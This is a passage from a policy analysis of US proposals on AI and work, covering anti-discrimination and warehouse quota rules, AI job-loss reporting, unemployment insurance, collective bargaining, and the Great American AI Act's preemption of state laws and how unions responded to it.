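The third bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), covers much more than work, including housing, credit, insurance and policing. At work it applies to hiring, pay, management, promotion and dismissal. Its main difference from Title VII is that it would directly cover developers as well as the companies that use their products, so someone like Mobley would not have to argue that a vendor was an employer's agent.

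The bill would also make unequal results easier to challenge. If an algorithm affected one group more than another, the company would have to show that the practice was necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest. It would still lose if another method could serve that interest with less disparity. Under Title VII, a worker usually has to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, which is difficult when a vendor keeps its program secret. The bill would let a court treat the whole algorithm as one practice unless the company proved that the algorithm's parts could be separated.

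It protects people less after a decision than the No Robot Bosses Act does. The FTC would have up to two years to decide when people could ask for a human decision or an appeal. The bill only directs the FTC to study whether requiring explanations is feasible. The picker might therefore be able to sue over discrimination before having any right to an appeal about the scanner. The FTC's rules might also be narrow, because the agency proposed in July 2026 to treat laws like Colorado's as partly preempted.

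Employers would worry most about the penalties. A state attorney general could seek $15,000 per violation or 4% of a company's average annual revenue, whichever was greater. For a company with $50 million in revenue, that would be $2 million, even if the discrimination was unintentional and affected only a few applicants. But large penalties encourage companies to test their software early, and the bill removes one reason not to by exempting tests meant to find discrimination.

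The bill also exempts companies' use of algorithms to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which would probably lead to litigation. The Justice Department argued that a comparable exemption in Colorado's first AI law violated equal protection. The federal exemption might survive if companies used it only to advertise jobs more widely, but it would be more vulnerable if they used it to decide whom to interview.

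### California's warehouse quota law

California's SB 947 is the closest state counterpart to the No Robot Bosses Act, but it is too new to have a record. California's warehouse quota law, in force since January 2022, shows what happens when a state tries to regulate this kind of management.

The law requires large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing about any quota that applies to them and what may happen if they miss it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal breaks or using the bathroom. A worker who thinks a quota has done this can ask for 90 days of their own work-speed data. In the scanner case, those records would show the two missing days, but the law wouldn't require anyone to reconsider the dismissal.

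In June 2024 the state's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses east of Los Angeles, finding that the company had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas and judged workers partly by how their colleagues were doing. The commissioner considered that a quota too. For workers, a target that moves with everyone else's speed may be worse than a fixed one, because they can't know during a shift how fast they need to work.

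Amazon's defense depended on the word "quota". The broad definitions in the federal bills would make a similar defense harder, but they would also cover some spreadsheets. Amazon's fine was $100 per violation, which is small for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in annual sales. Under the House version of the No Robot Bosses Act, a worker who won statutory damages would get at least $5,000 per violation, and the worker or a union could sue without waiting for a state official to act.

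## Job-loss data, income support and collective bargaining

Limits on surveillance and automated decisions help workers and job applicants, but they do little for someone whose employer no longer needs a person to do the work. On job loss, the letter's signers mostly just praised members of Congress who had introduced bills on labor market data, again without naming any.

### Why official figures can't isolate AI

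The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers every month how many people they laid off, but not why. Its survey of households doesn't ask why either, and people who have lost a job may not know the employer's real reasons. Employers also report each worker's pay to their state for unemployment insurance, but most states don't ask what job the worker did.

The economist Liya Palagashvili urged lawmakers at a Senate hearing to add occupations to those pay records, according to a July summary by Senator Banks (2026), an Indiana Republican. The added data would show which jobs were shrinking, but not whether AI was the reason.

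Layoff notices are another possible source of data. Under the federal WARN Act, employers with at least 100 workers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't have to say whether AI played a part. New York State added a checkbox for this to its own form in March 2025, and no employer ticked it in the first few months. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, or employers may not have wanted to admit that it did.

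Even an honest employer may not know how AI has affected its staffing. If software takes over a third of the work of 30 people, the company might lay off ten of them, keep all 30 and take on more customers, or stop replacing people who leave. Executives also have reasons to misstate the cause of a layoff. Blaming AI can sound better to investors than admitting that sales are down, while blaming weak sales can anger the public less.

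### What employers would have to report

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the nonprofit research institute GovAI, covers six bills that members of Congress introduced in the year to March 15, 2026. The bills mainly aim to measure AI's effects on work and to train people for different jobs. One would set up an "Economy of the Future Commission". The signers probably had some of these bills in mind when they wrote to Congress six weeks later.

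The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act has the most direct reporting rule. Its sponsors are Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Public companies, some private companies and federal agencies would report to the Labor Department every quarter, according to Particle News' *Hawley, Warner unveil bipartisan bill to track AI's workforce effects quarterly*. They would report how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, how many they had retrained, and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of automation. The department would publish summaries on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website.

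GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Suppose an insurance company starts using AI to draft claims decisions in the same quarter that it loses a big customer. It lays off 60 claims handlers. It would have laid off 40 of them anyway because of the lost customer, so AI caused the other 20 layoffs. Because of AI, the company also decides not to replace 15 people who resign, and it cancels a contract with a call center, which then lays off 30 people.

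| What happened | Jobs lost because of AI | What the insurer might report |
|---|---|---|
| It laid off 60 claims handlers | 20 | 0 to 60 |
| It left 15 jobs unfilled | 15 | 0 to 15 |
| The call center laid off 30 people | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 0 to 75 |

If the insurer attributed all its job losses to the lost customer, it would report none from AI. If it attributed them all to AI, it would report 75, which is close to the true figure only because two errors nearly cancel out. The call center's 30 layoffs might never appear in anyone's AI figures, because the call center might be too small to have to report or might truthfully say that it had lost a client.

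Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked at the hearing for standard definitions so that companies' answers would be comparable. A clearer definition would help, but the insurer couldn't use it to work out how many people it would have laid off without the software.

Palagashvili suggested getting around this by linking companies' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and pay. The insurer would then report only whether it used AI, and researchers would work out the effect. If it laid off 30% of its claims handlers, and similar insurers that had lost a big customer but didn't use AI laid off 20%, the difference would be ten percentage points, or 20 jobs, which is the correct number of layoffs due to AI. Real comparisons are less reliable, because companies that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways.

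Representative Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) takes some of both approaches. Its contents list includes AI questions in federal surveys, voluntary reporting by companies and new disclosures under the WARN Act. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026) warned employers that the draft would directly affect how they handle layoffs. But the insurer's layoffs would probably not trigger a WARN disclosure. At a site with 1,000 workers, the WARN Act generally applies when an employer lays off a third of them or closes a whole unit, and 60 layoffs are only 6%.

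### The evidence on AI and employment

AI had not yet caused widespread job losses in the United States by late October 2026, Blake reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefits in 2026 were about 211,000 a week, the same as just before the pandemic, according to the National Employment Law Project's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (2026). The Project signed the letter and has an interest in making the problem sound urgent, so its agreement that mass unemployment had not arrived carries some weight.

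Benefit claims can miss people who have just left college and can't find a first job, though, because they usually can't claim. An opinion piece in Common Dreams cited New York Federal Reserve data showing that unemployment among young college graduates had averaged 5.5% over the past year. Apart from a brief peak during the pandemic, that was the highest sustained level since the aftermath of the 2007–2009 recession. The figure doesn't show that AI was responsible, since new graduates struggle to find work whenever employers hire less.

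Studies from 2025 that tried to isolate AI's effect disagreed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with workers in less exposed jobs. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs had fallen 13% relative to the others, even after the economists allowed for changes that affected a whole company. Older workers in the same jobs did not see a similar fall.

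Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of AI on workers' pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024, matched the answers to official records, and ruled out an average effect larger than about 1%. The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear sign that AI had disrupted the US job market as a whole in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

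These results may be compatible. A company can stop hiring beginners while keeping all its existing staff, and averages barely change because beginners are a small share of all workers. The Danish study also covers earlier and much weaker AI systems. All three studies are too old to tell us much about the systems employers were using in late 2026. The evidence fits a harder start for some young workers better than a general loss of jobs, but even the harder start is far from certain.

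In August 2026, 27% of people in a Gallup survey feared that technology could soon make their job obsolete, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

### What the lead organizations want from unemployment insurance

The lead organizations began publishing the detail the letter lacked almost six months later, starting with the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, released on October 21. Its author, Mary Beech, argues that Congress should strengthen unemployment insurance for everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. Under that approach, nobody would have to determine whether the insurer's 60 claims handlers lost their jobs because of AI or because of a lost customer.

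States run unemployment insurance under a 1935 federal law and set most of the rules themselves. In most states, benefits last up to 26 weeks. When unemployment is high, an extension adds 13 or 20 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. Some states offer much less. Florida pays at most $275 a week, sometimes for only 12 weeks, so a laid-off claims handler there could get only $3,300 in total.

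Beech wants higher benefits that last longer, and broader eligibility rules that vary less between states. The Economic Policy Institute's *Section 3. Eligibility* proposed in 2021 to cover anyone who had worked at least 300 hours, spread over at least two of the past six quarters. States now usually base eligibility on earnings, which makes it harder for low-paid and part-time workers to qualify. Under the institute's rule, someone who had worked 12 hours a week for 25 weeks would qualify even at the minimum wage. A graduate who had never had a job still wouldn't qualify, though the evidence of harm from AI is strongest for young people.

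*Solidarity Insurance*, a plan from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, would fill that gap by covering people new to the job market. It would also make it easier to claim benefits after quitting a job that had become much worse, including because of AI. That would be expensive, and it would be hard to police because states would have to judge how bad a job had become.

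Two Senate bills give specific figures for higher and longer unemployment benefits. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act two days after Beech's brief came out. Under the bill, benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, Blake reported. It would also set federal minimums and cover more kinds of workers. Three other Democrats co-sponsored it, including Schumer, by then the Senate minority leader. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had proposed in September that benefits replace at least 75% of a worker's wages for 26 weeks. A claims handler who earned $1,000 a week would get at least $19,500 under Kelly's plan, almost six times Florida's $3,300.

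These ideas are older than the current worry about AI. The *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, from Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, would have set minimums for how long benefits last and the share of wages they replace. It would also have abolished the unpaid waiting week that many states impose. Bennet, who also co-sponsored Wyden's bill, based his case for his own bill mainly on the experience of the pandemic.

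Wyden's 8.5% unemployment threshold for 52 weeks of benefits suits a deep recession better than the collapse of one occupation. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so if AI put 2 million of them out of work, an unemployment rate of 4.5% would rise to only about 5.7%. It would still be far below the threshold, even if most of the 2 million had little hope of finding similar work.

Beech also wants to change employers' incentives. A company now usually pays a higher unemployment tax when more of its former workers claim benefits, which discourages layoffs but also gives it a reason to contest claims. The Economic Policy Institute's *How proposed UI reforms correct flaws in current policy* proposes tying the tax rate to changes in the total hours a company's employees work. The insurer would then gain nothing by contesting its claims handlers' benefits. Its tax rate would also rise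 if it left the 15 jobs unfilled, which doesn't affect the rate now because nobody files a claim.

### Whether AI needs its own program

Some people want special help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. One precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that gave income support and retraining to people who lost jobs because of imports. Workers had to show that trade was the cause, and the program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022 after Congress let it lapse. Beech warns that an AI program could have the same problems with eligibility and renewal.

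The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* similarly argues that nobody knows whether AI will hurt young or mid-career workers more, so a program designed for one group could miss the people who turn out to need it.

NELP draws the same conclusion from the pandemic. When weekly unemployment claims jumped to 6.6 million, Congress had no time to reform the system, so it added three temporary programs. One covered people the states excluded, another added weeks of benefits, and the third raised the weekly payment. The programs addressed the same weaknesses Beech wants Congress to fix in advance.

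Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* supports higher and longer unemployment benefits but points out that the system was never meant to handle large, prolonged disruptions or to retrain anyone. Someone whose whole occupation is disappearing may use up 26 weeks of benefits before finding out what else they could do. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan proposes a new kind of insurance for disruption from AI and estimates its cost.

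Congress could combine the two approaches by raising ordinary benefits first, since that helps people however they lose their jobs, and adding retraining for particular occupations once better data showed which ones were shrinking. But GovAI doubts that training programs could grow fast enough if AI's effects came quickly.

### When an employer must bargain over new technology

The letter's most surprising omission was collective bargaining. The lead organizations addressed this omission on November 30 with the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. In it, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs but need unions to win the protections they want.

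The National Labor Relations Act requires a private employer to negotiate with its workers' union over pay, hours and working conditions. The act doesn't mention AI, so the duty depends on how the employer uses AI. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain before installing hidden cameras at work. An employer would probably also have to bargain before using software that scores workers for discipline.

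It is less clear whether an employer must bargain over software that replaces workers. Suppose the insurer's claims handlers had a union. The company could cite *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer closing part of its business for economic reasons had to negotiate over the effects, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. The union could cite *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), in which the Court made a company bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's. The union seems to have the better comparison, because the insurer would still be handling claims and would only have replaced the workers with software. But the company would argue that buying software is the kind of investment decision the 1981 ruling exempts from bargaining.

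Even where an employer has a duty to bargain, it must negotiate in good faith but doesn't have to agree. If the two sides reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually impose its final offer. The Economic Policy Institute has pointed out that employers that break the law face no fines. More than nine in ten private-sector workers have no union, so the duty doesn't cover them.

Unions with enough leverage have still won limits on AI. The Center for American Progress Action Fund's *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs* describes contracts that protect jobs, restrict surveillance and give workers a share of the gains from higher productivity. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, film and television writers won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. Claims handlers would find it harder to win such a contract because the insurer already has software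 that does much of their work, whereas a studio can't easily replace a whole profession of writers during a strike.

Poydock and Sanders want Congress to pass the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, or PRO Act. The bill would add fines for employers and let unions collect fees from everyone they represent, including in states that now forbid this. The House passed versions of it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did.

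The PRO Act would also speed up first contracts. According to the AFL-CIO's *The PRO Act Is the Key to America's Future*, a newly certified union could require the employer to start bargaining within 10 days. If the two sides had no contract after 90 days, they would go to mediation and, if that failed, to an arbitrator, who would impose a two-year contract. This could matter for AI because the arbitrator could require advance notice of new software or severance pay for people it replaced, even if the employer objected.

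The arbitration rule, however, covers only first contracts, so it wouldn't help an established union whose employer introduced AI later. The PRO Act also wouldn't settle the dispute between the insurer and its union over whether replacing people with software requires bargaining. Congress could settle it by making AI a mandatory subject of bargaining. Center for American Progress (2025) has urged states to do that, but they can do so mainly for public employees, since federal law governs bargaining in most of the private sector.

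### Bargaining for a whole industry

A union that wins protections at one company may put that company at a disadvantage. Suppose the insurer agreed to keep its 60 claims handlers, each paid $60,000 a year, while a rival without a union laid off the same number. The rival would save $3.6 million a year in wages and could use the money to cut prices. If the insurer then lost customers, the claims handlers might lose their jobs anyway.

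In sectoral bargaining, unions and employers negotiate minimum standards for a whole industry, and the standards apply to every company in it, whether or not its workers have a union. In *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, published by the Center for American Progress, Aurelia Glass argues that a large union membership isn't always enough to protect workers through a technological change. Modeling the center published in March 2026 suggested that sectoral bargaining could more than double the share of US workers with a collective agreement. That share is now only about 11%, so doubling it would still leave most workers without one.

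The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, treats industry-wide rules as one part of a larger package. Its *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) recommends making it easier to organize and bargain, strengthening protections at work and enforcing existing rules. One aim is to avoid writing a new law for each technology. A later post, *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance*, gives priority to organizing the industries where AI could change the most jobs and unions have the fewest members.

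The Center for American Progress's approach could, in principle, help the insurer's workers sooner, because an industry agreement could cover them before they won a union election. But it would require a major change in federal law, whereas workers can start organizing under current law. The Roosevelt Institute's approach would do more to ensure that workers had people on site to check whether the company was following the agreement.

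Employers would object that one agreement can't suit both a national insurer and a firm with 20 employees. A multi-year agreement could also become outdated, the same problem the letter's signers saw in a fixed federal standard. Negotiators could reduce both problems by varying the minimums with company size and reopening the AI terms every year, but that would require more bargaining.

### Senator Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act

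Kelly introduced his bill on September 24, 2026. It would create an "AI Horizon Fund" financed by three new taxes on the largest technology companies, according to Roll Call. The taxes would apply to digital advertising revenue, AI use measured by the data it generates, and AI companies' "excess profits". Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time.

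Besides higher unemployment benefits, the fund would pay for programs that move people from paid public service into jobs that depend on human judgment, trust or physical presence. It would also support small businesses and people who want to start one. A council of AI experts, including some from labor, would oversee the fund.

The $30 billion would not last long in a crisis. If the fund paid the full $19,500 for each laid-off claims handler and had no other expenses, it could support about 1.5 million people. More than four times as many filed new unemployment claims in the worst week of the pandemic. Once the $30 billion ran out, the fund would depend on the taxes, and Kelly's office did not immediately answer when Roll Call asked how much they would raise.

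The insurer wouldn't pay any of these taxes, although it decided to lay people off. Its AI supplier would pay if it was large enough, and might raise its prices to cover the cost. The tax on advertising has even less to do with job losses, since a company can earn a lot from ads without replacing anyone. The advantage of this design is that no tax inspector has to decide which layoffs AI caused.

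Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists backers from two groups that signed the letter, Randi Weingarten of the AFT and Al Sharpton of the National Action Network. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien, whose union didn't sign, also praised the bill. So did Jon Shirley, a former Microsoft president, who thought AI companies should pay to fix the harm they cause. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, was more restrained and said it was good to see policies aimed at reducing AI's harm to workers.

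Kelly introduced the bill without any co-sponsors. Bernie Sanders also had none for a more radical bill in June. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The tax would give the government a 50% stake in the companies, and the public would receive dividends. If AI companies became extremely profitable, Sanders' plan would probably raise more than Kelly's, but it would also make the government an owner of the companies it was supposed to regulate.

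### Cost, incentives and hiring

The obvious objection to better unemployment benefits is the cost, but much of it arises only if people lose their jobs. If AI causes little unemployment, Congress will have spent little on longer benefits. This is a better reply than the one in NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, which argues that every dollar of benefits produces nearly two dollars of local economic activity. That is a good reason to pay benefits in a recession, when shops and workers would otherwise be idle, but the benefits wouldn't pay for themselves unless governments collected more than half of the extra activity in taxes.

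Generous benefits may also make people slower to take a new job. A claims handler who used to earn $1,000 a week and gets $750 in benefits would gain only $50 a week by taking a job that pays $800. With benefits of $500, the gain would be $300. The effect may be smaller than this example suggests. Peter Ganong and colleagues found that the large supplements Congress added during the pandemic slowed people's return to work only slightly, though the supplements were temporary and the period was unusual.

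Slower job searches can also have benefits. A claims handler who can spend two more months looking may earn more for years than one who takes the first job available. Many people can't afford to wait for a suitable job. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 37% of respondents couldn't cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent, according to Equitable Growth.

The effect on hiring is harder to dismiss. Employers pay for most unemployment benefits through payroll taxes, so higher benefits could make each new employee more expensive. The Economic Policy Institute's hours-based tax could also discourage hiring, because a company might avoid adding staff for a busy year if it expected a higher tax rate when it later cut hours. Kelly's taxes avoid this problem because they fall on technology companies' revenue and profits rather than on payrolls. However, his tax on AI use would treat AI that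 helps a nurse write up notes the same way as AI that replaces a claims handler, so it could discourage the kind of AI that Shuler says unions want.

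## How Congress responded

Neither the Senate AI working group nor the House Democratic AI commission, the two congressional groups the letter mentions, seems to have answered it publicly. HR Dive could not reach their leaders before publishing its story on the letter. Individual members may have answered privately.

The signers had allies in Congress, but the clearest support for their cause came before the letter. The main AI bill that followed also had other origins.

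### Earlier support from lawmakers

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, launched the commission on December 9, 2025, to build the party's expertise on AI over the following year. Its co-chairs are Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the House science and commerce committees, are ex officio co-chairs. In the announcement, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025), Jeffries and the five co-chairs talked mostly about innovation, competitiveness and safety, and only Foushee mentioned workers.

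The Congressional Labor Caucus, a group of pro-union House members, tried to correct this on March 5, 2026. In a letter from its four co-chairs, the Labor Caucus (2026) urged the commission to oppose preemption and make collective bargaining central to Democratic AI policy. The letter touched on all eight of the AFL-CIO's priorities, including copyright and government purchasing, which the April letter left out. It also included a poll that did address work, in which 64% of people were uncomfortable with AI screening job applications.

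The April letter's signers wanted the commission to listen to members with expertise in labor protections but didn't name any. In its own letter, the caucus had already asked the commission to consult caucus members often, so the signers were probably backing that request.

Senator Mark Kelly, the Democrat behind the AI Horizon Fund, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, went further on April 6 by endorsing the AFL-CIO's principles by name and urging the Trump administration to build them into federal AI policy and purchasing. Shuler praised both lawmakers in *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, published by Kelly's office.

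Fitzpatrick's signature shows some Republican support for labor's program, but only from one member. The two lawmakers wrote to Trump and several of his officials, so they didn't commit to any bill. They also asked for collective bargaining to be a central way for workers to shape AI. That request had poor prospects because the administration had been especially hostile to bargaining by federal employees, as FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House* pointed out.

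### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, five weeks after the letter, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte of California and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They had begun work on it long before the letter. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal analysis of the draft, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, persuaded her to support the bill.

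The central bargain in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is that states give up some power over AI developers and the federal government takes on more. No state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before making a model available, including setting its training goals, training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

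Under the draft's savings clauses, states could still enforce laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws on what happens once a model is available, including how people use it. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The audits would cover only catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as certain events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Examples include cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. Auditors would not have to check whether a model was unfair to job applicants.

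The audit requirement would also expire after three years. If Congress renewed the preemption but not the audits, states could not bring back audit laws such as the one in Illinois, and the largest developers would face no audit requirement.

### What the draft offers workers

The draft's workforce title consists mostly of training, data collection and studies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a new research hub in the Labor Department, AI questions in federal surveys and a voluntary program for companies to share data on their use of AI. The department would also publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead.

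These measures would help fill the gaps in official data. The forecasts seem especially well designed, because the department would have to give a range for each occupation and later publish a score for its accuracy. A claims handler deciding whether to retrain could learn what the government expected and how much to trust it. But the first forecasts could take more than a year to appear, and the draft provides no money for retraining.

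Only one of the seven sections in a chapter called "Worker Protections and Adjustment Assistance" puts a duty on private employers. That section would add a statement about AI to the layoff notices that the WARN Act already requires. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to say so, describe the AI, estimate the share of job losses it caused and list any attempts to retrain people.

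A company could comply with the law by making a good-faith estimate of how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose a larger insurer laid off 400 of the 1,000 people at one site, partly because of AI and partly because it had lost customers. One manager might attribute 100 of the layoffs to AI and another 300, and either figure would be acceptable. The Labor Department would issue guidance on making the estimate, but the insurer still couldn't use it to determine how many people it would have kept without the software.

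The draft requires the AI statement only for mass layoffs, but the WARN Act also requires notice of "plant closings", which include shutting down a whole unit within a workplace. If the insurer in the earlier example closed its claims unit and replaced all 60 people with software, it would have to give them notice but apparently wouldn't have to mention AI. The sponsors could fix this by adding two words to cover plant closings.

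The draft provides only for research on income support. The Labor Department would study an assistance program for people who lose their jobs to AI, drawing on the lapsed program for workers hurt by imports, and publish the results within two years. The research hub would separately review options such as unemployment insurance within 18 months. Workers who lost their jobs just after the bill passed would probably use up their unemployment benefits before either report came out.

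The most useful new right for workers, in a different part of the bill, would protect people who report violations of federal law related to AI. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill defines "employer" broadly enough to include almost any business, although Trahan's office describes this as a rule for AI companies. It would therefore seem to protect a recruiter who told a federal agency that her company's résumé software was illegally rejecting older applicants.

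The warehouse worker with the broken scanner would gain less, because complaining about a program's mistake isn't reporting a crime or a civil violation, and no federal law forbids firing someone based on bad data. Bullock similarly objects that AI companies' own staff would have no protection if they reported a serious danger that didn't involve breaking the law.

### The review rule under the draft

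Whether the draft would override a state's worker protections depends on whether they govern the development of AI or its use. The review rule, which stops employers from dismissing a worker on software's recommendation until a person has reviewed the case, governs use. The warehouse could comply without changing its software, because a manager only has to look at the scanner log.

The rule would apply even if the warehouse company had trained the model itself. The company would then count as a developer, but under the draft a model is deployed once it is available for use. The company would already be using a deployed model when the software recommended a dismissal, so state law could govern what the company did next.

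Other state rules would come closer to the line.

| State rule | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| A manager must review any dismissal that software recommends | Stays in force |
| Employers must tell workers that software rates them | Stays in force |
| Employers may use only software that has passed a bias test | Uncertain |
| Developers must test a model for bias before releasing it | Blocked for three years |
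| Developers must publish a summary of their training data | Blocked for three years |

The uncertain case is a rule about use that puts pressure on developers. If employers in a state could buy only tested software, vendors would have to test their models or lose sales there. Bullock thinks judges would look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law on meat sales because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. An employer might reply that it could test the software itself after buying it, without the vendor changing how it trained the software.

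Bullock expects courts to block more than the table suggests. He thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's new AI law and some of California's regulations on automated decisions. He may be right about parts of both, but the savings clause seems to protect Colorado's explanation and review rights because they apply when an employer makes a decision. Nobody can be sure, because Congress has never used the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption law and no court has interpreted it.

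Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety group that signed the April letter, doubts the line can work at all. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that protections for workers "inevitably reach the development layer", because fixing a model that fires people or holds down wages means changing how its developer trained it. That claim is too strong for dismissals, since a manager who finds the scanner fault can save the worker's job without changing the model.

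ARI's argument is stronger for decisions about hiring and pay. A recruiter who checks one rejected application may find nothing wrong, because the bias shows up only across thousands of applicants. Correcting the bias could require a different model. ARI also points out that the evidence may be in training records that only the developer has. An applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law and ask a judge to order the developer to hand over those records. But a state probably couldn't require developers to keep them.

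Some workplace software would fall outside the preemption. The draft defines an AI model as one whose values come from machine learning, so a program that averages a worker's scans per hour wouldn't be one. States could regulate even the design of such a program.

The draft would change very little for the dismissed warehouse worker. The worker would still get a review in a state with the review rule, but nothing in a state with no AI law, because the draft contains no federal rule on dismissals by software.

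### How the draft compares with the letter

The table compares the draft with the six requests in the April letter.

| Request | What the draft would do |
|---|---|
| Act urgently | It moved the debate forward, but the sponsors released it for comment, not for a vote |
| Center workers in any broad AI law | It has a workforce title, with no limits on monitoring or automated decisions |
| Have the House Democratic AI commission listen to labor experts | A bill can't settle this |
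| Set a national baseline of protection | It adds AI statements to some layoff notices and protects some whistleblowers |
| Let states go further | They could on the use of AI, but not on its development |
| Avoid a narrow or rigid framework | Preemption would expire after three years, and the Commerce Department could update some rules sooner |

The signers had praised earlier bills on labor market data, surveillance, and civil rights. The draft does a lot about labor market data but almost nothing about the other two. Its workforce title is much closer to the White House's preference for training and research than to the AFL-CIO's principles.

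The draft leaves states more freedom than labor's criticism might suggest. California's SB 947 is much more likely to survive under it than under the White House's March framework. The sponsors gave the signers a good part of what they wanted on state workplace laws, but much less on the federal minimum, which matters most to workers in states without such laws.

The draft would affect state rules on AI development in two ways. It would replace rules on catastrophic risk with federal ones, and it would block rules on bias in training without replacing them.

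### Labor and the commission reject it

The unions rejected the draft almost at once. Randi Weingarten of the AFT and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union jointly responded "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, and called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. They said they were echoing a statement from the AFL-CIO, so the federation evidently opposed the draft too.

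Weingarten and Nelson also complained that the proposal would give "free rein" to a handful of billionaires. This is unfair to the sponsors on catastrophic risk, because the largest developers would face federal audits and heavy fines for the first time. The phrase fits employers better, because they would be almost as free as before to use AI on their workers.

Shuler's criticism was more general. At the AFL-CIO's convention that month, she complained to Axios of a "dearth of leadership" among elected officials on putting workers at the center. The phrase about workers also appeared in the letter the federation had signed six weeks earlier, and she plainly didn't think Congress had acted on it.

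House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the day it was released. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer said that the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment" and that they didn't support it as it stood. They said they had spent months consulting labor, industry and others, and that many of those groups agreed the draft was no basis for a productive dialogue.

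The commission's co-chairs didn't support the bill, which is what the signers would have wanted, but not necessarily for the signers' reasons. The co-chairs didn't mention preemption, monitoring or dismissals, or say what changes they would need to support it. Bullock objected that if such an ambitious framework wasn't adequate, it was hard to see which bill was.

Two weeks later, a broad coalition asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. The organizer, Demand Progress, counted more than 130 groups in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The true number of organizations may be slightly lower, because the list includes the "Minnesota House of Representatives" and the "Minnesota State Senate". This presumably means that individual members signed, not that either chamber voted.

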